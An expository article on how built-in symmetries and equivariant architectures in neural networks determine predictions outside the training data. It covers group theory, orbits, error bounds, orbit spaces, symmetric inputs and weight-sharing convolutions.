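# Built-in symmetries and equivariant architectures as assumptions that fix extrapolation

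## Training data, unseen inputs and symmetry groups

In machine learning, a symmetry of a task is a transformation of the input that leaves the correct output unchanged or changes it in a known way. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when the cat sits further to the left. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. Engineers can design a neural network to obey such a symmetry for every setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These designs are called equivariant architectures. Convolutional networks, which treat every part of an image alike, are the best-known example. Physicists and chemists use networks with rotational symmetry to simulate matter atom by atom.

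Researchers value built-in symmetry mostly because it saves training data, but it also determines a network's predictions for some inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose a network is trained on a molecule in only one orientation, and its architecture forces it to predict the same energy for every orientation. Its prediction for that orientation then determines its predictions for all the others. These are as accurate as the first if the symmetry holds in nature, but may be badly wrong if it does not. Stating this exactly requires some statistics and some group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

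### Functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output, such as a label. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes training as a choice among functions. The designer first fixes a class of functions, for instance all those that a given network can compute as its weights vary. Training then selects one with low average error on the training examples, and the designer tests it on held-out data, which comes from the same source but was not used in training.

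The training distribution is the source from which the training data are drawn, and the training support is the set of inputs it can produce. (For inputs that vary continuously, the support is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability.) The support is much larger than the training set. If a collection holds only daytime photographs, the support still includes daytime photographs that nobody has taken yet, but no night-time ones. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines interpolation as inference about the function inside the support and extrapolation as inference about it outside the support.

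Many changes between training and use alter only how often inputs appear. Snow, for example, may be rare in the training photographs and common later. Rigorous guarantees exist for this kind of reweighting as long as no input becomes too much more common than before. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from the out-of-support case, where test inputs fall in a region that had probability zero in training. In that region, a deep network can do arbitrarily badly unless its designer adds further knowledge.

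A toy case shows why. Let every training input be a number between 0 and 2, and let the correct output be its square. Here are three functions that fit:

- f₁(x) = x²
- f₂(x) = x·|x|, which is x² for positive x and −x² for negative x
- f₃(x) = x² for positive x and 0 for negative x

The three functions all equal x² between 0 and 2, where the training data lie. Each fits every training and held-out example perfectly, so a test on a million new points from that range gives all three the same score. At −1.5, their outputs are 2.25, −2.25 and 0. Any other function on the negative numbers, combined with x² on the positive ones, would fit the data equally well.

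Where there is no training data, the predictions of ordinary learning methods depend more on the method than on the data. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted several models to data from a cubic curve, with inputs between −2 and 2, and then examined their predictions over a wider range. The linear model continued in a straight line. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, went flat at the edge of the data. A small neural network matched the curve almost perfectly inside the interval and behaved arbitrarily outside it.

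The same problem occurs in practical systems as well as toy curves. D'Amour and colleagues trained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data but differed, sometimes widely, on tests designed to resemble practical use. Some of those tests compare subgroups within the ordinary test set, so their inputs lie within the support of the training data. A held-out score is an average, so it constrains a model only weakly where data are rare and not at all outside the support.

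Tom Mitchell gave the general argument in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). If a learner of yes-or-no labels considers every function that fits its examples, then for any unseen input, exactly half of those functions output yes and half output no. The learner can draw a conclusion about the new input only if it has a bias, which Mitchell defines as any basis for preferring one function to another besides fit with the examples.

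Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual biases into three families. The first assumes that a formula, such as a straight line, holds everywhere. The second assumes a mechanism, such as a physical law or a causal structure. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that each input mixes two parts, one that determines the label and stays within its training range, and one that may drift out of its range. The third assumes that general properties, such as monotonicity, smoothness or periodicity, carry over from the support to everywhere else.

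These assumptions remove very different amounts of freedom. Shen and Meinshausen measure the remaining freedom as the largest possible disagreement between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree on the support. For linear functions, this disagreement is zero unless the support is degenerate. If the assumption is only that the function never changes faster than a rate L, two functions can differ by as much as 2Lδ at a distance δ from the support, because one can rise at rate L while the other falls at rate L. For increasing functions with no limit on their steepness, the disagreement is unbounded.

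Periodicity is a symmetry. In Pfister and Bühlmann's example, the function satisfies f(x) = f(x + k) for every whole number k, so data from one period determine it on the entire line. Symmetry assumptions in general work this way. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) says that a symmetry reduces "the space of possible interpolants", the functions that fit the data, to those that respect the symmetry.

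### Groups, actions and orbits

The rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing one of the four, the rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing, and each rotation can be undone by one of the four. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) defines a group as a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. Associativity means that (ab)c = a(bc). The set must also contain an identity element, which changes nothing, and an inverse for every element.

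The order in which transformations are applied can matter. Quarter-turns of a picture commute, but reorderings of a list do not in general, and neither do rotations in three dimensions. For example, tipping a book forward and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different position than turning it first and then tipping it.

The definition excludes some familiar operations. Blurring or cropping a photograph destroys information, so neither has an inverse. Rotations by at most ten degrees do not form a group either, because two in a row can add up to twenty degrees.

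A group action assigns each element of the group a transformation of the inputs. The identity must leave every input unchanged, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying the single element gh. The notation gx means the input x after g has been applied. One group can act on many things. For example, the same quarter-turn that permutes the corners of a square can also move the pixels of an image.

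The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein give the example of the Mona Lisa, whose orbit under quarter-turns contains four pictures. Because a group contains inverses, y = gx implies x = g⁻¹y, so if y is in the orbit of x, then x is in the orbit of y. Because a group is closed under composition, y = gx and z = hy imply z = (hg)x, so z is also in the orbit of x. Every input therefore lies in exactly one orbit.

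Orbits of the same group can differ in size. Reordering the list (1, 2, 3) gives six lists, but reordering (3, 3, 5) gives only three, because swapping the two 3s has no effect. The transformations that leave a particular input unchanged form its stabilizer. For a finite group, the size of an input's orbit is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabilizer, so the orbit of (3, 3, 5) contains 6/2 = 3 lists. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (Ayres, Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) quotes this standard result.

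### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant under a group if its output stays the same when the input moves along its orbit:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x.

It is equivariant if the output moves along with the input:

f(gx) = g f(x) for every g and every x.

On the right-hand side, g acts on outputs, and it may act on them differently than on inputs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, use separate symbols for the two actions to make this clear. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves outputs unchanged.

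The choice of output action is part of the assumption, as the toy functions show. The function f₁(x) = x² is invariant under the group with two elements, "do nothing" and "change the sign", since (−x)² = x². The function f₂(x) = x·|x| is equivariant if the group also changes the sign of the output, and f₃ is neither. Both f₁ and f₂ respect the same group and fit the same data, but they disagree at every negative number, so knowing that a task "has reflection symmetry" would not be enough to choose between them.

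Three examples recur throughout this field.

When an image is shifted, the group consists of translations by some number of pixels across and up. The label "cat" is invariant, while an outline of the cat is equivariant because it has to move three pixels to the right when the cat does. Real images have edges, though, so a shift pushes some pixels out of the frame and leaves a gap on the other side. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) treats a group acting on the whole image as not quite the right description, because a rigid motion makes sense only for part of a bounded image. It uses a groupoid instead, a structure in which only some pairs of transformations combine.

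Simulations of matter increasingly rely on machine-learned potentials, models that take the positions and types of atoms and return the energy and the forces. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, list the operations that leave the energy unchanged: translation, rotation, inversion through a point and the exchange of identical atoms. For a rotation Q and an arrangement of atoms R, *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) gives the rules E(QR) = E(R) for the energy and F(QR) = Q F(R) for the forces. If the energy rule holds for all arrangements, the force rule follows from it. Differentiating both sides of the energy rule with respect to R gives Qᵀ∇E(QR) = ∇E(R), and multiplying by −Q gives the force rule, because force is the negative gradient of the energy, F = −∇E.

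**Reordering a set.** A computer stores a set as a list, but the order of the list has no meaning. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) studied networks for such inputs. One task was to add up a collection of digits, where the answer is invariant under every reordering. Another was to estimate the red-shift of each galaxy in a cluster, a measure of its distance. This task is equivariant because there is one output per galaxy, and reordering the galaxies reorders the outputs in the same way. The number of possible reorderings grows from 40,320 for eight elements to about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for thirty-two.

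### Finite, compact and unbounded groups

Some constructions with symmetry average over the whole group, and whether that average exists depends on the group's size. It always exists for a finite group, where *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) gives each element the weight 1/|G|, with |G| the number of elements. Each of the four quarter-turn rotations therefore has weight 1/4, and each ordering of eight objects has weight 1/40,320.

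There are infinitely many rotations, but they form a compact group, which roughly means that the group is closed and bounded, as turning through 360 degrees leads back to the start. Compact groups also have a uniform distribution, called the Haar measure. For rotations in the plane, it makes all angles equally likely.

Translations can be arbitrarily large, and so can rescalings of brightness. No uniform probability distribution exists on such a group. If one existed for shifts along a line, every one-metre stretch would have the same probability, and since there are infinitely many such stretches, the total would be zero or infinite rather than one. Ayres and colleagues mention two solutions. One is to average over a compact subgroup. This helps with the rigid motions of space, which include the rotations, but not with translations alone, where the only compact subgroup is the shift by zero.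 The other is to choose a non-uniform distribution that suits the application, such as shifts of up to a few metres. Image software often uses a cruder remedy and wraps the image around, so that pixels leaving on the right come back on the left. A 64-by-64 image then has only 4,096 distinct shifts, so the group is finite.

### Symmetry of the function, of the model and of the data

The statement "this problem is rotationally symmetric" can refer to the true function, the trained model or the data distribution, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues write as f, h and p. The true function f gives the correct output, and it is symmetric if f(gx) = g f(x) for every rotation g. The model h is what training produces, and it is symmetric if h(gx) = g h(x). The density p describes how likely each input is, and it is symmetric if p(gx) = p(x), so that an input and its rotated copies are equally likely. Where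 an input does not completely determine its label, Ayres and colleagues state the first condition in terms of probabilities, requiring every label to be as likely given gx as it is given x.

The symmetry of the function being learned does not depend on how the model is designed. An 8 turned upside down is still an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9, so reading digits is not invariant under half-turns.

A model's symmetry is built-in if the architecture enforces it whatever the weights are, and learned if an unconstrained model picks it up approximately from examples. Training on a symmetric task does not guarantee learned symmetry. In an experiment in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), the correct answer depended only on the median, spread and range of a list of numbers, so their order was irrelevant. For lists of 32 numbers, an unconstrained model with 100,000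 training examples reached 81.0% accuracy, against 99.3% for a model with the invariance built in. The unconstrained model's predictions also changed when the same numbers were reordered. The average distance of its predictions from their mean over reorderings, where 0 means perfect invariance, fell from 0.277 with 1,000 examples to 0.151 with 100,000. For lists of eight numbers, the same measure fell to 0.024.

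A model's symmetry has to be checked directly, because a more accurate model can still violate it. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* tests two altered versions of a textbook formula for the energy of a cluster of atoms. One adds a term that depends on the cluster's orientation, and the other adds a term that depends only on the atoms' distances from the centre of mass. The orientation-dependent version has the smaller average energy error (0.024 against 0.089) but violates rotational symmetry, which the other version satisfies to machine precision. Checking the energy under rotation would have missed the violation, because the added energy happens to be the same in every orientation for that particular cluster, and only the forces fail to rotate with it as they should.

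The true function can be perfectly symmetric even when the data are not. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) calls this distributional symmetry breaking and illustrates it with photographs of baseballs and coffee mugs. Baseballs appear at any angle, but mugs mostly stand upright with the handle to one side, even though a mug is the same object upside down. The paper also observes that theoretical results on the benefits of equivariance almost always assume that an input x and its transformed version gx are equally likely.

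If the data distribution is exactly symmetric, the training support contains the whole orbit of each of its points, so no transformation in the group leads from a training input to an unseen region. Results that assume this symmetry are therefore about learning from fewer examples inside the support. A symmetry can constrain a model's outputs outside the support only when some transformed copies are missing from the data, as with the upside-down mugs or the negative numbers in the toy example. Fitting a restricted slice of orientations can then determine a symmetric model on the entire orbit, as *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) states for models that predict how a physical scene will change.

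## How an assumed symmetry determines outputs on unseen inputs

If a model has the right built-in symmetry and correctly labels an upright mug, it must also correctly label the same mug upside down, even if every mug in the training data was upright. The argument has three premises. As before, f is the true function and h is the model; the symmetry group is G and the training support is S.

1. The true function has the symmetry: f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in G and every x in S.
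2. The model has the same symmetry exactly: h(gx) = g h(x) for every g in G and every input x.
3. The model is right on the training support: h(x) = f(x) for every x in S.

If all three conditions hold, the model is correct on every orbit that contains at least one point of S.

To prove this, take any input y on such an orbit, so that y = gx for some x in S. If the symmetry is an invariance, then

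h(y) = h(gx) = h(x) = f(x) = f(gx) = f(y).

The second equality uses the model's symmetry, the third its accuracy on the support, and the fourth the symmetry of the true function. For equivariance, the transformation g comes along:

h(y) = h(gx) = g h(x) = g f(x) = f(gx) = f(y).

The proof does not depend on how far y is from the training data, how large the network is or how it was trained.

### Evidence for the premises

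Held-out data can test whether the model is accurate on the support, at least on average. Testing the model's symmetry takes no labels, because it only requires comparing h(gx) with g h(x). Wang (2026) proves in *Certified World Models* that one only needs to check a set of generators, which are transformations whose combinations produce all the others. If h is equivariant under a and under b, then h(abx) = a h(bx) = ab h(x), so h is also equivariant under ab. One quarter-turn generates all four rotations of a square, and 31 swaps of neighbouring elements generate every ordering of a list of 32.

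The symmetry of the true function is much harder to test. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) considers training data with infinitely many copies of the sequence (A, B), all labelled C, and no copy of (B, A). For an ordinary statistical learner, the label of (B, A) is undefined because that sequence has probability zero in training. A network with more capacity would do no better, since the data don't determine the label.

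Data can contradict an assumed symmetry only where the training distribution can produce at least two inputs from the same orbit. For example, if (A, B) and (B, A) both occurred with different labels, invariance to order would be false. If only one of the two sequences can occur, no amount of training data can contradict the assumption. This is also the case in which extrapolation requires the assumption, so the reasons for believing it must come from outside the training data.

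Physical laws are a good source of symmetries. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2020) starts from the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. Shifting a solution in space or time gives another solution, and so does rotating or reflecting it, adding a constant velocity to it, or rescaling lengths, times and speeds together in the right proportions. Suppose a forecasting function takes the recent past of a flow w and returns its next state. The transformed flow gw also solves the equations, so the function must take the past of gw to the next state of gw, which is what equivariance means. The derivation also requires the boundaries and external forces to have the symmetry. This condition can fail for an ocean current, because shifting the current on a map does not shift the coastline.

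Mouli and Ribeiro give a weaker argument, based on how people collect data. They assume that whoever assembles a dataset tries to vary the things that affect the label. If all the pictures are upright, that is some evidence that orientation doesn't matter. Their method therefore assumes invariance to each group of transformations on a given list unless the training data contradict it. This seems reasonable for photographs of mugs, but less convincing for a robot that has only worked at a level table, because tilt affects where objects slide even though nobody varied it.

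### Models that are not exactly right

No trained model is perfect on its training support, so the exact argument needs a version with errors. Let e(x) = ‖h(x) − f(x)‖ be the distance between the model's output and the correct one. Suppose that the group acts on outputs by maps that preserve distances, as rotations and reflections do. If the model and the true function are both equivariant, then

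e(gx) = ‖h(gx) − f(gx)‖ = ‖g h(x) − g f(x)‖ = ‖h(x) − f(x)‖ = e(x).

The error is therefore the same at every point of an orbit, so the average error on a dataset equals the average error on a copy with g applied to every example.

Wang proved this earlier, in the paper on exact equivariance, for models that predict how a physical scene will change. The result holds for any setting of the weights, so even an untrained equivariant network performs equally badly in every orientation. Wang notes that equivariance extends whatever accuracy a model has to every orientation but does not make the model accurate. In one experiment, the training data covered only a limited range of orientations, and the model's squared error in every orientation was about 43% of that of a predictor that always predicts no change.

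The average error can still change between training and use, because different orbits can have different errors. Suppose the error is 0.1 on some orbits and 1 on others. If 90% of the training inputs lie on the low-error orbits, the average is 0.19. If only half of the inputs in use do, the average rises to 0.55, although the error on each orbit has not changed.

For the error to stay the same, the symmetry's action on outputs must also preserve distances. The rescaling symmetry of the Navier–Stokes equations does not, because it multiplies speeds. A forecast for a flow that is twice as fast (and correspondingly smaller in space and time) has twice the error in its speeds, although the error relative to the speed of the flow is unchanged.

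If the model is only approximately equivariant, the triangle inequality gives a weaker bound. Let δ be the largest distance between h(gx) and g h(x). Then

e(gx) ≤ ‖h(gx) − g h(x)‖ + ‖g h(x) − g f(x)‖ ≤ δ + e(x).

A small δ does little harm in a single prediction, but it can matter a lot when a model feeds its outputs back in to predict many steps ahead. In *Certified World Models*, Wang constructs a case in which an initial defect ε makes the errors at x and gx differ by εe^(λT) after T steps, where λ is the rate at which nearby states move apart. With λ = 1, a defect of 0.001 grows to more than 1 in seven steps. With exact equivariance the defect is zero, so the error is equal across the orbit at every step.

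Wang also proves a converse: if a model h has constant error along orbits for every equivariant true function, then h must itself be equivariant. Wang assumes that no transformation except the identity leaves x unchanged, which ensures that some equivariant true function agrees with h at x. For that function, the error at x is zero, so the error at gx must also be zero, which means that h(gx) = g h(x). An unconstrained network may have nearly equal errors across orientations on one task, but this can't be guaranteed in advance for all symmetric tasks.

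### Counting the functions that remain

When the input space is small, we can count exactly how many functions a symmetry rules out. A function from four-bit strings to 0 or 1 has 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, with two possible outputs for each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions.

Now suppose the order of the bits doesn't matter. The output can then depend only on the number of ones, which is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The 16 strings form five orbits, and only 2⁵ = 32 functions are constant on each orbit. Suppose the training data contain the labels of 0000, 0001 and 0011.

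| Number of ones | Strings in the orbit | Labelled example | Inputs whose output is now known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 0001 | 4 |
| 2 | 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 | 0011 | 6 |
| 3 | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 1111 | none | 0 |

The three labels determine the output at 11 of the 16 inputs. Two orbits contain no labeled input, so 2² = 4 order-blind functions fit the data. Without the symmetry, the three labels determine only three outputs, and 2¹³ = 8,192 functions fit the data.

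The four remaining rules can still be very different. If the labels are 0, 0 and 1, the true rule might be "at least two ones", "exactly two ones", "two or three ones" or "two or four ones". All four give the same answers on the first three rows of the table, and assuming that order is irrelevant gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The choice of which strings to label also matters. Labels for 0001, 0010 and 0100 would determine only four outputs, because all three strings lie in the same orbit, and 16 order-blind functions would remain. One label from each of the five orbits would determine the function completely. Ayres and colleagues use this idea to decide which examples are worth labelling. They compare orbits instead of individual inputs to avoid labelling what is effectively the same example several times.

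A smaller symmetry group determines fewer outputs. Suppose the output stays the same only when the bits rotate around the string, so that 0011 becomes 0110, then 1100, then 1001. The string 0101 is no longer in the orbit of 0011, because rotation keeps neighbouring 1s together (the last bit counts as a neighbour of the first). There are six orbits and 64 invariant functions. The same three labels determine nine outputs and leave eight possible functions.

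### A quarter of a ring

The continuous case works the same way. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane and the training data fill a quarter of a ring, with distances from the centre between 1 and 2 and angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If we assume that rotating an input about the centre leaves the correct output unchanged, the orbits are circles around the centre.

Suppose the training data cover only a wedge, one quarter of the ring between radius 1 and radius 2. Every circle around the center with a radius in that range passes through the wedge. If the true function is rotation-invariant, a rotation-invariant model that is right in the wedge is therefore right on the whole ring, although three quarters of the ring contains no training data. Circles with a radius below 1 or above 2 miss the wedge, so the data and the symmetry do not determine the function there. For example, the true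 function could be the square of the radius everywhere, or it could equal the square of the radius up to 2 and stay at 4 beyond that. Both functions are continuous and rotation-invariant, and they agree on the whole ring, but at radius 3 their values are 9 and 4.

By comparison, a smoothness assumption requires that the function never change faster than a rate L. Wang shows that under this assumption no learner, however large, can guarantee an error of at most ε at inputs further than ε/L from the data.

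Suppose every label in the wedge is 5 and L = 1. The point at radius 1 and angle 225 degrees is about 1.85 from the nearest training input. Smoothness alone therefore allows any output from 3.15 to 6.85 at that point, while rotation invariance allows only 5.

The two assumptions together narrow the possible outputs more than either does alone. If the point moves out to radius 2.1, it is about 2.9 from the training data, so smoothness alone allows any output from 2.1 to 7.9. Rotation invariance alone allows any value, because no training input has that radius. But invariance determines the function on the whole ring, and the point is only 0.1 from the ring, so the two assumptions together confine the output to between 4.9 and 5.1.

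### The space of orbits

In both examples, the data and the symmetry together determine the function on some orbits but not on others. The set of all orbits is called the quotient space, or orbit space. It has five points for the bit strings whose order doesn't matter, and it is the half-line of possible radii for rotations of the plane. According to *Group invariant machine learning by fundamental domain projections* (2022), approximating an invariant function is equivalent to approximating a function on the quotient space.

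Extrapolation therefore takes place in the space of orbits. In the ring example, a function of two coordinates becomes a function of the radius alone, with training data at radii between 1 and 2. Predicting its value at radius 3 is ordinary extrapolation, and the answer again depends on the learning method. Any model whose only input is the radius is rotation-invariant, whatever it predicts at radius 3.

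A maximal invariant is a quantity that takes a different value on each orbit, such as the radius or the number of ones. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) proves that any maximal invariant is sufficient for representing invariant predictions. For equivariant predictions, the paper chooses one representative input from each orbit. Given a new input, one moves it to its representative, predicts the output there, and applies the reverse transformation to that output. The representatives could be 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111 for the bit strings, and the points on a single ray from the centre for the plane. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call such a region a fundamental domain, since its transformed copies cover the input space and overlap only at their edges.

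How much smaller the problem becomes depends on the group. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) gives the dimension of the orbit space for smooth compact groups:

dimension of orbit space = dimension of inputs − dimension of group + dimension of a typical stabilizer.

For rotations of the plane, the orbit space has dimension 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The three atoms of a water molecule have nine coordinates, and placing the centre of mass at the origin leaves six. Rotations in space form a three-dimensional group, and no continuous family of rotations leaves a bent molecule unchanged, so the orbit space has dimension 6 − 3 + 0 = 3. The two bond lengths and the angle between the bonds can serve as its coordinates. If the training data contain only ordinary bond lengths in one orientation, rotational symmetry extends the predictions to every orientation, but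 it does not determine the energy of a molecule with a badly stretched bond.

Finite groups don't lower the dimension. Exchanging the two hydrogen atoms swaps the two bond lengths, so a model needs data on only half of the possible shapes, but describing each shape still takes three quantities.

### How far translations reach

A rotation can't change a point's distance from the centre, so rotational symmetry can't determine outputs beyond the largest radius in the data. Symmetry under translations doesn't have this limit, because repeated translations can move a point any distance away. *Representing and Learning Functions Invariant Under Crystallographic Groups* (2023) studies functions that repeat like a wallpaper pattern or a crystal. The orbit of a point under such a pattern's symmetry group is infinite, with one or more copies of the point in every tile, but the orbit space is compact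 because each orbit has a representative in a single tile. Data that cover one tile therefore determine the function over the whole plane, just as one period determines a periodic function on a line.

An input a billion tiles away is then as predictable as one in the next tile. Similarly, a forecaster that is equivariant under shifts in time makes the same prediction if the same flow occurs a century later.

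A symmetry can hold throughout the training data and still fail farther away. A wallpaper pattern stops at the edge of the wall, and measurements from the middle of the wall don't show where the edge is. Under a smoothness assumption, the range of possible outputs widens with distance from the data, which gives some warning that a prediction may be wrong. A symmetry assumption allows only one output at any distance, so if the symmetry fails beyond some point, predictions there can be wrong without any such warning.

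### Inputs that are themselves symmetric

Equivariance also restricts which outputs a model can produce, even inside the training support. Suppose g belongs to the stabilizer of x, so that gx = x. Then

h(x) = h(gx) = g h(x).

So g must also leave the output unchanged, which means the output has at least as much symmetry as the input. Physicists call this Curie's principle, after Pierre Curie, who argued in 1894 that the symmetries of a cause reappear in its effects.

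A quarter-turn leaves a square centred at the origin unchanged. If an equivariant network takes the square as input and returns an arrow in the plane, a quarter-turn must leave the arrow unchanged too. Only an arrow of length zero satisfies this, so the network can't output a direction for the square.

*Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (Smidt, Geiger and Miller, 2020) demonstrates the effect with two small training tasks. One equivariant network quickly learned to move the corners of a rectangle accurately so that they formed a square. A second had to turn a square into a rectangle, and it failed no matter how long it was trained. Because nothing in the square favours the x-axis or the y-axis, the network's output at each corner had two equal peaks, one for a rectangle stretched along each axis.

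This doesn't contradict the three-premise argument, because an equivariant true function has to satisfy the same restriction. The difficulty arises when the input doesn't determine the outcome recorded in the data. A pencil balanced on its tip falls in one particular direction, although the physics is the same in all directions around the vertical. The symmetry applies to the probabilities, so the pencil is equally likely to fall in any direction. A network that predicts a single arrow for the direction of fall minimises its expected squared error by predicting the average over all directions, which is zero.

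Inputs that are almost symmetric cause trouble too. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, consider an equivariant function whose output changes by at most k times the change in its input. They prove that

‖g h(x) − h(x)‖ ≤ k ‖gx − x‖.

Suppose a quarter-turn moves a slightly distorted square by only 0.01, and the network's output changes by at most k = 10 times the change in its input. The tip of the network's output arrow then moves by at most 0.1 when the square is turned. Since a quarter-turn moves the tip of an arrow by √2 times the arrow's length, the output arrow can be at most about 0.07 long. To produce a longer one, the network would have to be more sensitive to small changes in its input.

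Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that when a finite group acts linearly on continuous inputs, and every element except the identity moves some input, the exactly symmetric inputs have zero volume, so a random draw from a smooth distribution will almost never produce one. They give three reasons why symmetric inputs still matter. Some inputs are discrete, such as graphs, where many nodes may occupy equivalent positions. Symmetric arrangements are often over-represented in physical data because they have special properties. And common network layers set negative numbers to zero, which can make the internal representation of an input symmetric even when the input is not. Designers can avoid the restriction that equivariance places on outputs for symmetric inputs by adding random noise to the input or using a weaker form of equivariance, though the noise may have to be large enough to hurt accuracy.

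## How symmetries are built into neural networks

Designers can give a network an exact symmetry before training starts. Most restrict each layer so that no setting of its weights can break the symmetry. Others leave the network unrestricted and transform its inputs and outputs.

### Shared weights

A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs. If it takes 100 numbers and returns 100 numbers, it has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. With W_ij as the weight from input j to output i, the outputs are

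y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j.

Suppose the 100 positions form a ring, like temperature sensors around a pipe, and the layer has to commute with shifts. Moving every input one place along must then move every output one place along and change nothing else. The number that was at position j is now at j + 1, and the sum that was at output i has to appear at i + 1. This works for every possible input only if

W_(i+1)(j+1) = W_ij for all i and j,

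where position 101 means position 1. The weight therefore depends only on the difference i − j, which can take 100 values. The layer becomes

y_i = Σ_j w_(i−j) x_j,

and this operation is a convolution. On a ring of four positions, the rows of the weight matrix would be (a, b, c, d), (d, a, b, c), (c, d, a, b) and (b, c, d, a). The layer commutes with shifts whatever the values of the weights, so training can adjust them freely. Image networks usually also set most of the weights to zero, so that each output depends only on nearby pixels. That is a separate assumption about images and does not follow from the symmetry.

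If the layer has to commute with every reordering of the 100 numbers, much less freedom remains. A reordering can carry any position to any other, so the 100 weights that connect a position to itself must all be equal. It can also carry any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so the remaining 9,900 weights must be equal too. This leaves two weights, and Zaheer and colleagues write the layer as

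y_i = λ x_i + γ Σ_j x_j.

For example, with λ = 1 and γ = −1/100, the layer subtracts the mean from every number. In general, a layer has one free weight for each orbit of the group on pairs of positions. The 10,000 pairs form 100 orbits under shifts and two under reorderings.

A layer with two weights can't do much, but real networks store many numbers, called channels, at each position. With 64 input channels and 64 output channels, λ and γ become 64-by-64 matrices, and the layer has 8,192 weights. An unrestricted layer between the same 6,400 inputs and 6,400 outputs would have about 41 million weights.

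Between linear layers, a network applies a nonlinearity to each number separately, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step treats all positions alike, so it also commutes with shifts and reorderings. If two layers h₁ and h₂ are equivariant, then so is the network that applies one after the other:

h₂(h₁(gx)) = h₂(g h₁(x)) = g h₂(h₁(x)).

Repeating the same step extends the result to any number of layers. The group may act differently on the numbers passed between two layers than on the input, as long as both layers assume the same action on those numbers. A single layer that isn't equivariant can break the symmetry of the whole network, as happens in image networks that pad the edges of a picture.

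This use of shared weights is older than deep learning. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that if a one-layer network computes a function that is invariant under a group, it can do so with equal weights on all features that the group turns into one another. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980) applied the same feature detectors at every position of an image, and around 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. John Shawe-Taylor studied weight sharing for general finite groups from 1989. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites Shun'ichi Amari's work from 1978 and a 1996 paper by Shawe-Taylor and Jeffrey Wood as early sources of the idea of equivariance. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended convolution in deep networks from shifts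 to rotations and reflections. A table in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) sorts later networks by their symmetry group, including networks for hexagonal grids, volumes and the sphere.

### Quarter-turns of an image

An ordinary convolution does not commute with rotations. A filter that responds to vertical edges stops responding when a quarter-turn makes the edge horizontal. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original image with the filter turned the opposite way, then rotating the output. If a layer applies all four rotated copies of a filter, a quarter-turn of the image only rotates the responses and changes which copy produces each one.

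Let f(y) be the brightness at pixel y and ψ a learned filter. For each rotation r and position t, the layer computes

F(r, t) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − t)).

One filter thus produces four maps of responses, one for each orientation. Now rotate the image by u, so that the brightness at y becomes f(u⁻¹y). Substituting y = uz gives

F′(r, t) = Σ_z f(z) ψ(r⁻¹(uz − t)) = F(u⁻¹r, u⁻¹t).

So each map turns with the image and moves to the next orientation's place, and the responses themselves keep their values.

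Later layers take all four maps as input. With g and h each standing for a position together with an orientation, such a layer computes

F_next(g) = Σ_h F(h) κ(g⁻¹h).

The learned filter κ depends only on the position and orientation of h relative to g, just as the weights on the ring depended only on i − j. A filter that detects a right-angled corner therefore detects it in all four orientations. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a neural network is equivariant under a group if and only if it has this convolutional structure.

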